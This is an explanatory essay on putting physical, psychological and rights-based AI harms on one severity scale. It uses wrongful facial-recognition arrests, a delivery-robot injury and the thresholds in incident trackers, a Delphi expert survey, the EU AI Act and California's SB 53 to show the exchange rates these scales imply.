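# Comparing the severity of physical, psychological and rights-based AI harms on one scale

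## What a severity scale measures

A severity scale for AI incidents gives each incident a level or number according to how bad the resulting harm was. Incident databases, regulators and researchers already use such scales, typically with a handful of named levels. Ratings are hard to compare across different kinds of harm, because a "3" for physical injury and a "3" for a rights violation need not represent the same amount of any one quantity.

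An official might have two cases and only one investigator to send. In one, a food delivery robot reversed into Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, and knocked her down in 2023. The police officer who attended noted a cut on her arm. Her lawyers now report a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026).

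The other file concerns Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman. A sheriff's office employee used a face recognition program to search for a match to grainy surveillance photos of a man suspected of trying to lure a child. The program returned Dillon as a possible match. In August 2024 police arrested him for the crime, which took place more than 300 miles from his home. He spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to post bond and lost income during the months before the prosecutor dropped the charges. These details come from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), a press release from the ACLU, the civil liberties group whose lawyers represent him.

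The official has to decide whether a fractured spine is worse than a night in jail for something you did not do, and no examination will settle that. A medical examination could only show whether Perez has a cut or a fracture.

### Incident, harm and severity

An incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. This is close to the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD counts events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to injury, violations of human rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, or damage to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, 2025). It uses the term "hazard" when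 the harm could plausibly happen but has not.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a stricter causal test, which counts a harm only if it would not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. It excludes the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check. Dillon's arrest seems to pass both tests. Police also made serious mistakes, according to his lawyers, but without the false match police would have had no reason to look at him.

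A person can be harmed physically, psychologically or through an infringement of their rights. Perez's fracture is a physical harm. For psychological harm, Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker might see the child cry, but the child could be harmed without crying, and psychological harm is much harder to verify afterwards than a broken arm.

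Rights-based harm is an infringement of a person's legal or moral rights, such as privacy, liberty or equal treatment, whether or not injury or distress follows. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a bad cheque after a false facial recognition match. The judge held that the US constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). On that reasoning, the arrest itself wronged Osorio and would have done so even if jail had caused him no injury or distress.

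One event can cause physical, psychological and rights-based harm. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, to a bank fraud, and she spent six months in jail. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that she alleges a violation of her civil rights, physical and mental injuries from her time in jail, and continuing panic attacks. She is asking for $10 million (*Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, ABC News, 2026). A damages claim puts different harms on a single scale, though an opening demand also reflects what a lawyer hopes to get.

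Severity is how bad a harm is, apart from how likely it was and who is to blame. The three are easy to confuse because investigators consider all of them. In January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator still opened an investigation to find out whether the car had shown appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The severity was low, but a severity scale doesn't measure two other things that bear on whether to investigate, which are the degree of fault and the chance of something worse across the roughly 3,000 vehicles with the same driving system.

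The number of people affected also needs its own column. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) discusses the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images of people an hour. The paper suggests that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while the millions of images together might rate 4 or 5. Someone who sees only the final "4" cannot tell whether one person was gravely harmed or many people were moderately harmed. It is clearer to judge the harm to one person first and then account for the number affected.

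Blame is harder to separate from rights-based harm than from injury. A broken arm is the same injury whoever caused it, but a night in a cell infringes someone's rights only if the authorities lacked adequate grounds for it. Someone rating severity therefore has to know something about the justification to tell whether there is a harm to rate. They can still leave out how culpable the detective was, including whether he was lazy, misled or malicious.

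### Why severity levels cannot be added

The arithmetic a scale permits depends on how much information its numbers carry. An ordinal scale fixes only the order, so level 3 is worse than level 2, but the step between them may be trivial or enormous. An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the steps. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a zero that means none of the quantity is present. "Twice as bad" is meaningful only on a ratio scale.

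Levels such as minor, serious and severe are ordinal, so the numbers assigned to them show only their order, and any other rising series would work as well. Adding these numbers can therefore produce a ranking that depends on which series was chosen. Suppose incident X caused two harms at level 3, while incident Y caused one harm at level 4 and one at level 1. X totals 6 and Y totals 5. If level 4 is renumbered as 10, the order of the levels and the information in the scale stay the same, but the ranking reverses, because Y now totals 11 and X still totals 6. Averages have the same problem.

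Ranking incidents by their single worst harm does give the same order after relabelling, since Y's worst harm is ranked above X's under either set of labels. The rule is legitimate but crude, because it ranks one person harmed at level 4 above a thousand people harmed at level 3. It also requires all the levels to come from one list. If physical injuries and rights violations each have their own five levels, there is no basis for comparing a 3 on one list with a 4 on the other.

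Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied a set of escalation rules to ten AI incidents. Two of the incidents, the deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users, scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none when rated against quantified descriptions of the levels. Regulators had treated both as severe, but the rules had no way to combine the 3s.

Knowing the gaps would still not be enough once incidents involve different numbers of harms. Take an interval scale on which one incident has a single harm scored 3 and another has two harms scored 1 each. The single harm leads, 3 to 2. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 2 to every score is allowed and leaves all the gaps intact. After that change the pair leads, 6 to 5. On a ratio scale the only permitted change is to multiply everything by the same positive number, as when converting metres to feet,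 and that never reverses a comparison of sums. Severity numbers that someone intends to total over many harms and many people therefore have to be on a ratio scale. (Even then, adding assumes that two harms together are exactly as bad as the two taken separately, which may be false.)

### Weights, anchors and exchange rates

A severity weight is a number of this stronger sort. It gives the badness of one harm to one person, from 0 for no harm to 1 for a harm as bad as one death. "No harm" and "death" are the anchors, the reference outcomes that fix the ends of the scale. Death has a practical advantage as an anchor. When Hoffmann and Frase's team coded incident reports, annotators identified death more consistently than any other harm, but they often disagreed about whether an intangible harm had occurred. People who agree that someone has died may still disagree about how much worse death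 is than paralysis.

The exchange rate between two harms is how much of one counts as equal to a given amount of the other, and it is found by dividing their weights. Suppose, for illustration, that death had a weight of 1, a spinal fracture with lasting pain 0.2, and a wrongful arrest with one night in jail 0.02. One fracture would then count the same as ten such arrests, and fifty arrests the same as one death. Many readers will find at least one of those figures absurd, but they can see which number to dispute, which they could not do if both harms were simply rated 3. The official with one investigator has to compare the harms even without writing down a number. Other things being equal, sending the investigator to Arizona treats one fracture as worse than one such arrest.

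Public health has used weights of this kind on a large scale. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, combines the burden of early death and the burden of illness in one number, as Wiedermann and Frick explain in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* (2014). Each health state gets a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. The total is then

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived in the state × its disability weight).

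Suppose a machine injures two people. One dies 20 years early, and the other lives for 30 years with a back injury whose weight, also invented, is 0.1. The burden is 20 + (30 × 0.1) = 23 DALYs, of which the back injury accounts for 3. On this scale, ten years with the injury count the same as one lost year of life.

The DALY calculation multiplies a disability weight, which describes a health state, by how long that state lasts. A severity weight for a whole harm, such as an arrest and what followed, must already include the duration, so the people judging severity need to know whether the person spent one night in jail or six months. The DALY also measures only health. Dillon's distress could count as a health state for as long as it lasted, but his loss of liberty would count as zero, so the wrongful jailing of a man who came out in perfect health would add nothing to the total.

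### What a common scale is for

The official has to decide which of the two files to handle first. Because each file involves one victim and one harm, the official only needs a scale that ranks different kinds of harm in a common order, but other uses require more than a ranking.

The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report both "serious harm to a person's health" and breaches of the EU law that protects fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable standard for how serious a harm to health must be, and that the rights requirement can't be applied until someone works out what counts as an infringement of each obligation. Also, without a common scale, nobody can check whether the two reporting thresholds require equally severe harm, or whether the law requires a report for a modest rights violation but not for a much worse injury.

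Tracking trends in total harm also requires a ratio scale. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, writes that the number of AI harm incidents has surged in recent years, but a count gives every incident the same weight. The coding scheme that Hoffmann and Frase built for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, records any physical injury, even scraped skin. Under such a scheme, the count could double in a year when total harm fell. The OECD promotes its common reporting form partly so that policymakers can compare incidents and assess their severity, and comparing years requires adding those severities up.

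Deciding how to spend money on prevention is probably the most demanding use of a severity scale. Hoffmann and Frase hope that harm data will direct resources to where prevention is needed most. Someone choosing between better rear sensors for delivery robots and an audit of police face recognition would want to know how much harm each prevents per dollar. They would have to decide how many knocked-down pedestrians are as bad as one wrongful arrest, and estimate how often each would happen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that incident data is also useful to people who evaluate safety measures and insurers who estimate risks. Insurers multiply the probability of a loss by its size, and the result is meaningless if the size is an ordinal level.

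One way to get severity weights is to ask people to mark each harm on a line from "no harm" to "death". Wiedermann and Frick reviewed the research on such marks for health states and concluded that they should be treated as ordinal only. Respondents tend to avoid the ends of the line, and the mark for one state shifts depending on which other states appear beside it. Three other methods ask for a choice or a trade. In a paired comparison, judges say which of two harms is worse, and a statistical model turns many such choices into distances between harms. In a person trade-off, they say how many cases of one harm are as bad as a given number of cases of another. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of a worst outcome, usually death, they would accept to avoid a harm that is otherwise certain.

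## The severity scales now applied to AI incidents

The scales that databases and regulators now use do not seem to be based on asking anyone for choices or trades of this kind. Their developers defined the levels themselves, using descriptions, head counts or sums of money. Several of the scales put deaths, financial losses and rights violations at the same level, so a reader who takes the levels literally can work out how much of one harm counts as equal to another.

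### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Tracker is a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that catalogues the risks of AI. It rates the harm in each report it takes from the AI Incident Database. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the group's *How is AI harming us?*.

Most of its harm categories come from the framework by Hoffmann and Frase. They divided harm into tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, and intangible harm, such as distress or a damaged reputation. They listed narrower categories under each and let users add more, but left severity levels to future versions.

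Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied a severity scale to the database. His *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) lists ten categories of harm: physical harm, financial loss, property damage, infrastructure damage, environmental damage, malicious content, unequal treatment, and harm to civil rights, privacy and democratic norms. The tracker now has 13 categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's grasp of what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Gomez and colleagues, working without a psychological category, had found that distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity did not match any of the level descriptions they were using.

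A large language model assigns the ratings. In the version that Mylius described, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first summarised the reports on an incident and listed the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. These discrepancies were more common in categories whose levels are defined in words than in those defined by numbers. In June 2026 the tracker still used a Claude Sonnet model, and a small trial found that even two human experts agreed only modestly on severity, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

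Mylius also wrote, "We do not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories." However, the MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a chart that sorts incidents by their "highest rating in any category". An incident rated 4 for privacy goes into the same bar as one rated 4 for physical harm, and both rank above every incident whose highest rating is 3. This ranking is valid only if each level represents the same severity in every category.

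*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses only the order of the severity levels and counts the incidents at each one. In data from June 2026, 1,166 of 1,498 incidents had the second-lowest recorded value, 1, for direct financial harm, and only 10 had a 5. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so most of those 1,166 may have caused no direct financial harm.

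Giudici and colleagues then calculated an index of how unevenly the incidents in each category were spread over the five positive levels, and suggested that the most concentrated categories might deserve closer attention when setting priorities. Environmental harm ranked highest. But the index is high whenever nearly all incidents are at the same level, even the lowest. If every incident had a 1 for environmental harm, the index would be 0.462, and the actual figure is 0.461. The top-ranked category is therefore one in which the tracker recorded almost no harm. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity. Their method avoids adding up ordinal labels, but it can't show which category of harm is worse.

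### Counts and adjectives

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a closely related scale in a survey of AI experts. They adapted it from Hoffmann and Frase's framework and an earlier scale by Mylius. The levels for four of its ten categories appear below in shortened form.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Privacy |
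|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most "limited restrictions" | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, nobody killed | $10,000 to $1 million | "Significant to severe" restrictions on thousands of people | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | "Major to widespread" violations affecting thousands | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
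| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | "Systematic" violations or near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe affecting millions | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

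Only the financial column has numbers at every level. The physical column has adjectives for injuries, then numbers of casualties. "Casualties" presumably means deaths, since level 2 already covers severe injuries. The privacy column has numbers of people at the middle levels and descriptions at the top and bottom.

The levels in the rights column differ mostly in their adjectives. Levels 2 and 3 both affect thousands of people, so a rater has to decide whether a violation is "severe" or "major", which many people would use interchangeably. This may partly explain why Mylius found more discrepancies in the categories that depend on wording.

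A different problem is that the numbers in the rights column make serious harm to one person hard to rate. Of the two cases in the previous section, Trudy Perez's fractured spine fits level 2, which covers severe injuries without loss of life, but Robert Dillon's night in jail has no obvious place. Level 2 for rights describes restrictions on thousands of people, and level 1 covers only limited restrictions, which the full table explains as "minor inconveniences". A rater who applied the scale literally would have to give a 1 to both the jailing of Dillon, who was innocent, and Angela Lipps's six months in jail.

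The official with one investigator would then send that investigator to Arizona, though nobody would have judged a fracture worse than a wrongful arrest. The ranking would come from how the columns count people, since one counts the injured individually and the other counts the wronged by the thousand. This difference in counting matters less for risks to whole societies, which Saeri and colleagues wrote their levels to rate. It would matter a great deal in the tracker, which rates individual incidents, if its rights levels have similar wording.

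### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues used this scale to compare 24 risks from AI, including fraud, discrimination, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. They ran a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, panellists see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and can revise their own.

The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts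 to reduce the risk.

Most of the 24 risks could cause harm in several columns. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level in such cases. The experts therefore had to treat a 5 in one column as equal to a 5 in any other, an equivalence that Mylius had declined to assert. The instruction also means that a risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top level in any one column, even the column where that level is easiest to reach.

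Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. All 24 stayed at 5% or more.

Saeri and colleagues also ranked the risks by mean severity, the average of the level numbers. The table shows their top five risks under business as usual. The last column shows what the mean would be if the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5.

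| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Mean if "catastrophic" counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4.6 |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 4.3 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 4.5 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4.4 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 4.1 |

Renumbering the level for a million deaths from 5 to 10 moves power centralisation above competitive dynamics. The level descriptions give no reason to prefer 5 to 10, since level 4 covers everything from mass casualties up to a million deaths. The differences among these five risks are small in any case, and the confidence intervals for their chances of catastrophe overlap widely.

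The 10% figure depends on where "catastrophic" begins, not on how the levels are numbered. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the level descriptions could move individual risks across it. They also note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. One of those definitions required 800 million deaths. The tournaments also had different forecasters, so the definitions can't explain the whole gap.

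Saeri and colleagues changed one level description before the survey began. The first draft classed a financial loss as catastrophic from $10 billion. Six experts tried out the draft, and the threshold proved too low because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They also doubt that harms at the same level are equally severe across columns. Their scale puts a permanent authoritarian regime at the same level as 1 million deaths, but they suggest it might belong nearer to 100 million.

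One panellist seems to have converted unfair discrimination into deaths and dollars and read its severity level off those columns, although the scale has a column for unequal treatment. The panellist wrote that pragmatic mitigations could not keep the toll of discriminatory AI below 100 lives over five years, and would struggle to keep the cost under $20 billion a year. These figures match thresholds on the scale, where level 3 for physical harm ends at 99 casualties and the top financial level starts at $100 billion, which is $20 billion a year for five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on harms that are easy to quantify.

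The scale had no column for psychological harm, which may have affected at least one ranking. In a separate question, all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI systems, came eighth on that list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the scale may not have fully captured the experts' concerns, though they also note that risks outside a person's own field can seem more salient.

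### Legal thresholds

Regulators mostly need to decide whether a company must report an incident, so they set a threshold rather than the five levels a researcher would use. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues note that these generally require harm to have already happened, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

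The word "serious" qualifies harm to health but not the infringement of rights. Read literally, the definition covers every infringement of the relevant obligations, however slight. If Dillon's arrest had happened in the EU, nobody would need to ask how bad a night in jail is, only whether it infringed one of those obligations. For Perez, someone would have to decide whether her injury was serious. (The reporting duty covers only AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, and a delivery robot might not be one.)

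The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to help companies with these terms, and took comments until 7 November. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says that providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued one.

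According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident meets the threshold in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. They object that this leaves out moderately severe incidents, such as a cyberattack that exposes 10,000 users' data and causes documented psychological harm. The harm to Perez and to Dillon also falls far below the threshold.

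The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes draft definitions for three tiers of harm (AI incident, serious AI incident and AI disaster) and two tiers of hazard. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Whether an incident qualifies therefore depends on who suffers the harm as well as how much there is, since an outage that a large city could absorb might overwhelm a small island.

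### The exchange rates inside the thresholds

When a law or a scale treats a number of people harmed and a sum of money as equally severe, dividing the money by the number of people gives an exchange rate. SB 53 uses thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people killed or seriously injured, or about $20 million per person. It also counts a serious injury the same as a death.

The same division works for the Delphi scale, using the lowest outcome that qualifies for each level. In the calculation below, "casualties" is assumed to mean deaths, and level 4 starts at 100 deaths because level 3 ends at 99.

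| Threshold | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Delphi scale, level 3 | 1 death | $1 million | $1 million |
| Delphi scale, level 4 | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
| Delphi scale, level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Delphi scale, level 5 in the first draft | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |

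The money value of a life implied by SB 53 is 200 times the one implied at the top of the Delphi scale. The Delphi scale is also internally inconsistent, because a death counts for ten times as much money at level 4 as at level 5. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold after the pilot, which multiplied the implied value of a life by ten. Their stated reasons concern only the size of financial losses.

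The privacy thresholds also do not scale in proportion to deaths. Level 3 starts at one death or the exposure of just over 1,000 people's identifiable data, and level 4 at 100 deaths or just over 1 million people's data. One death therefore counts the same as about 1,000 people's exposed data at level 3 and about 10,000 people's at level 4. The rights column has too few usable numbers for this comparison, although level 3 includes both a single death and "major" violations against thousands of people.

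A reporting threshold only has to pick out incidents bad enough to justify a report, so California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in property damage don't show that it values a person at $20 million. The legislature might have chosen them because it believes each outcome is at least bad enough to report. That could be true even if 50 casualties were a hundred times worse than the property damage. The $20 million figure follows only if both outcomes are just bad enough to justify a report. The legislature may also have had other reasons for its numbers. It might have set a high bar for deaths because police and coroners investigate them anyway, or it might have preferred round numbers.

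Other thresholds give odd results if read as prices. The EU's rules on computer failures in finance include thresholds of 100,000 affected clients and €100,000 of financial impact, according to Gomez and colleagues. That works out at €1 per client, whether the client lost access to an account for an hour or suffered something much worse. Another clause of SB 53 counts the theft of a model's internal parameters as a critical safety incident if it leads to even one death, or to bodily injury or property damage. The legislature presumably wanted to hear about thefts at a lower level of harm, and didn't think a life is worth 50 times more when a theft caused the death.

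The levels of a severity scale are even less precise than a legal threshold, because each one covers a range. Level 4 of the Delphi scale runs from 100 to 1 million deaths and from $100 million to $10 billion. If two outcomes at the same level are meant to be only roughly as severe as each other, the implied value of a death could be anything from $100 to $100 million.

The defence fails once someone uses the levels to rank different harms, because the ranking then depends on the exchange rates, intended or not. Gomez and colleagues concede that rating different harms on numbered levels "involves implicit commensuration", meaning it treats them as comparable without saying so. The Delphi study ranked risks that mainly cost money alongside risks that mainly kill people, and told experts to go by the worst column. At SB 53's rate, a loss of $100 billion would equal 5,000 deaths, which is level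 4, and a financial loss would have to reach $20 trillion to match a million deaths. With the financial threshold at $20 trillion, some of the 18 risks might well have dropped below 10%, even if every expert had made the same predictions about what AI will do.

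## Choosing what to measure and describing each harm

Anyone who wants to set exchange rates between harms deliberately, rather than discover them afterwards in a table of thresholds, must first decide what "worse" means. If researchers ask only whether a wrongful arrest is worse than a broken leg, one respondent might think about health and another about injustice. They would then learn little about either harm from the respondents' disagreement.

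### What "worse" could mean

The possible meanings differ most clearly when the victim notices nothing. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025) reports that, for at least two years, the city's police used a private network of more than 200 cameras that sent real-time alerts to officers' phones when face recognition software found a possible match. The cameras scanned every face that passed, and the city council had not approved their use, according to the ACLU. The police paused the alerts in April 2025. A tourist who spent a week in the city in 2024 might have walked past the cameras every day, matched nobody on the police list and never heard of the network.

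If "worse" means a greater loss of health, the tourist lost nothing. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates health losses worldwide, chose this meaning. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, suggest that people in different societies are more likely to agree about loss of health than about loss of wellbeing, which also depends on things like insurance and family support. But this meaning leaves out much of what people mind about a condition. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in earlier estimates to 0.20 in their survey, and they think the focus on health may partly explain the drop.

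Loss of wellbeing is broader. It would include Robert Dillon's fear of prison and his lost income, as well as any illness that followed his arrest. The tourist would still score zero on any ordinary measure of wellbeing, since the holiday went exactly as planned. (Some philosophers hold that a person is worse off whenever something they want fails to happen, even if they never find out. On that view the tourist may have lost something, but no questionnaire about how the tourist felt would detect it.)

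*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010) also implies that the tourist was unharmed. For Calo, nearly all privacy harm is either the unwelcome sense of being watched or the use of information against the person it concerns, and the tourist experienced neither. The cameras could still have violated the tourist's privacy, because Calo separates harm from violation. Someone who wrongly believes that they are under surveillance can likewise be harmed without any violation.

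In 1991, the criminal law scholars Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg proposed measuring a crime instead by how much it typically reduces a victim's living standard. They defined living standard as the means to a good life, however a particular victim uses them. According to Burton (2007), in *Criminalisation*, a rater first identifies which of four interests the crime affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. For each one, the rater decides whether the crime threatens bare subsistence, a minimal level of wellbeing, an adequate level or only an enhanced one, with threats to subsistence ranked as the most serious. The rater imagines a standard victim looking back over about a year, as if answering the question "How has your year been?"

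As von Hirsch explains in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*, this approach lets a rater compare burglary with assault because both affect a standard person's quality of life. It can also count the tourist's loss, since privacy is one of the means to a good life whether or not anyone feels its absence. However, the loss would probably count for very little. Burton applied the method to four cases of photography without consent, including photographing a child playing in a park and a housemate in the shower, and all four came out at the mildest of the four levels. Burton's intuition was that the shower case was worse, and all four jurisdictions in the comparison treated it as a crime, while none criminalised the photograph in the park. A scale with only four levels that must also cover homicide can't distinguish much between invasions of privacy.

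Another option is to measure the wrong done to the person. If the cameras infringed the tourist's rights, they did so whether or not the tourist noticed. Philosophers disagree about whether unnoticed watching is wrong. *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that covert watching is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it, but concedes that many people have a "stubborn intuition" that it is. An essay in The Point starts from that intuition and suggests that the wrong may lie in the violation of privacy itself.

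Someone who shares the intuition still has to say how large the wrong is. The law is little help because, as *Privacy Nicks* (2024) points out, it usually treats people as either having suffered a privacy violation or not. A measure of wrongs alone would also score a broken leg as zero if it resulted from an accident that was nobody's fault.

A scale for physical, psychological and rights-based harms therefore has to count both effects and wrongs. Researchers could ask raters, "Which was worse for the person it happened to, counting the effects on their life and any wrong done to them?" A drawback is that each rater decides how much the wrong matters. To find out how much the wrong affects the answers, researchers could ask a second group about the effects alone and compare the results. Some people would reject the question because they think rights can't be weighed against injuries.

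### Whose judgment counts

People who have lived through a harm know the most about it, but they may rate it as milder than outsiders do. In *Review of disability weight studies*, Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) report this pattern among patients, though they note that other researchers dispute it. The usual explanation is that people adapt to a condition by getting used to it, finding ways around it and changing what they expect from life.

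Adaptation may make patients better or worse judges of how severe their condition is. A man who has used a wheelchair for ten years may rate his condition as mild because he has learned that his life is good, which outsiders often fail to foresee. In *Harm*, a review of ways to measure the harm of crime, Paoli and Greenfield say that jury awards and surveys exaggerate lasting suffering because people underestimate their own resilience. But the man may instead have stopped noticing what he can no longer do, and Salomon and colleagues warn that his rating could then understate the loss of health.

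Adaptation makes a harm smaller if severity means loss of wellbeing, but not if it means loss of health or the wrong done. Someone who has adapted to losing the ability to walk still can't walk, and someone who no longer minds being watched is still being watched.

People who have suffered one harm can't compare it with most others from experience. Someone who was wrongly arrested has probably never had a psychotic episode, and nobody can rate death from experience. Professionals have seen a wider range of cases, which is why the Global Burden of Disease study took its first weights, in 1996, from a panel of ten health professionals. But when doctors rate a condition, they may unwittingly count the other illnesses that usually accompany it. A more basic problem for AI harms is that no profession sees all of them. A surgeon who treats fractures, for example, may know little about wrongful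 arrests.

The argument for asking the general public is mainly democratic. Severity weights influence how governments spend money and whom they protect, so they should reflect the public's values. *A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of studies using a public panel rose from 14% in 2004–2011 to 32% in 2012–2021. But the public can get the facts wrong. Paoli and Greenfield cite evidence that Americans in opinion surveys tended to underestimate the harm of violent crime relative to property crime.

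The choice of panel can change the results. In a Zimbabwean study, the rankings by health professionals and the public had a correlation of only 0.32, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The study covered just 22 conditions and 68 judges, so the figure is imprecise. In Burkina Faso, health professionals rated seven of nine conditions as less severe than the public did.

For AI harms, it seems best to have people who have suffered a harm and professionals who deal with it supply the facts and check the description, and then have a sample of the public make the comparisons. The checking matters because the public would depend heavily on the description. Charalampous and colleagues found that 53% of the studies they reviewed did not report whether or how anyone had checked that the descriptions were valid.

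### How wording changes the answer

A harm description is the short standard text that judges read or hear to learn what happened to the affected person. For household interviews in the 2010 Global Burden of Disease survey, researchers chose conditions they could explain in 35 words or fewer and described symptoms and lost abilities in everyday language. The text for a dislocated shoulder, for example, mentioned pain and trouble with dressing and cooking.

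*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) repeated the online part of the survey in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and limited new descriptions to 70 words. Respondents read about two people and chose the healthier one. Most of the resulting weights look sensible, but profound intellectual disability got a weight of 0.213 and chronic back pain got 0.365. Taken literally, these weights mean that a lifetime of chronic back pain is much worse than a lifetime of profound intellectual disability.

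Haagsma and colleagues offer two explanations. The descriptions were brief and did not name the condition, so respondents may not have grasped how much it affects a person's life. Respondents may also have thought that someone with an intellectual disability isn't ill, and so picked that person as the healthier one. A fuller description would help if the first explanation is right, but the second would call for a different question. Other researchers have criticised asking who is "healthier" on similar grounds, and that question also couldn't be used to rate the harm of a wrongful arrest.

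Leaving one symptom out of a description can greatly change a condition's weight. In the 2010 survey, a treated spinal cord injury below the neck had a weight of 0.047. The European researchers added incontinence to the description and got a weight of 0.298, about six times as high. They also surveyed different people, but that probably explains little of the change, because 82% of the 172 conditions whose descriptions stayed the same had European weights within the margin of error of the 2010 ones.

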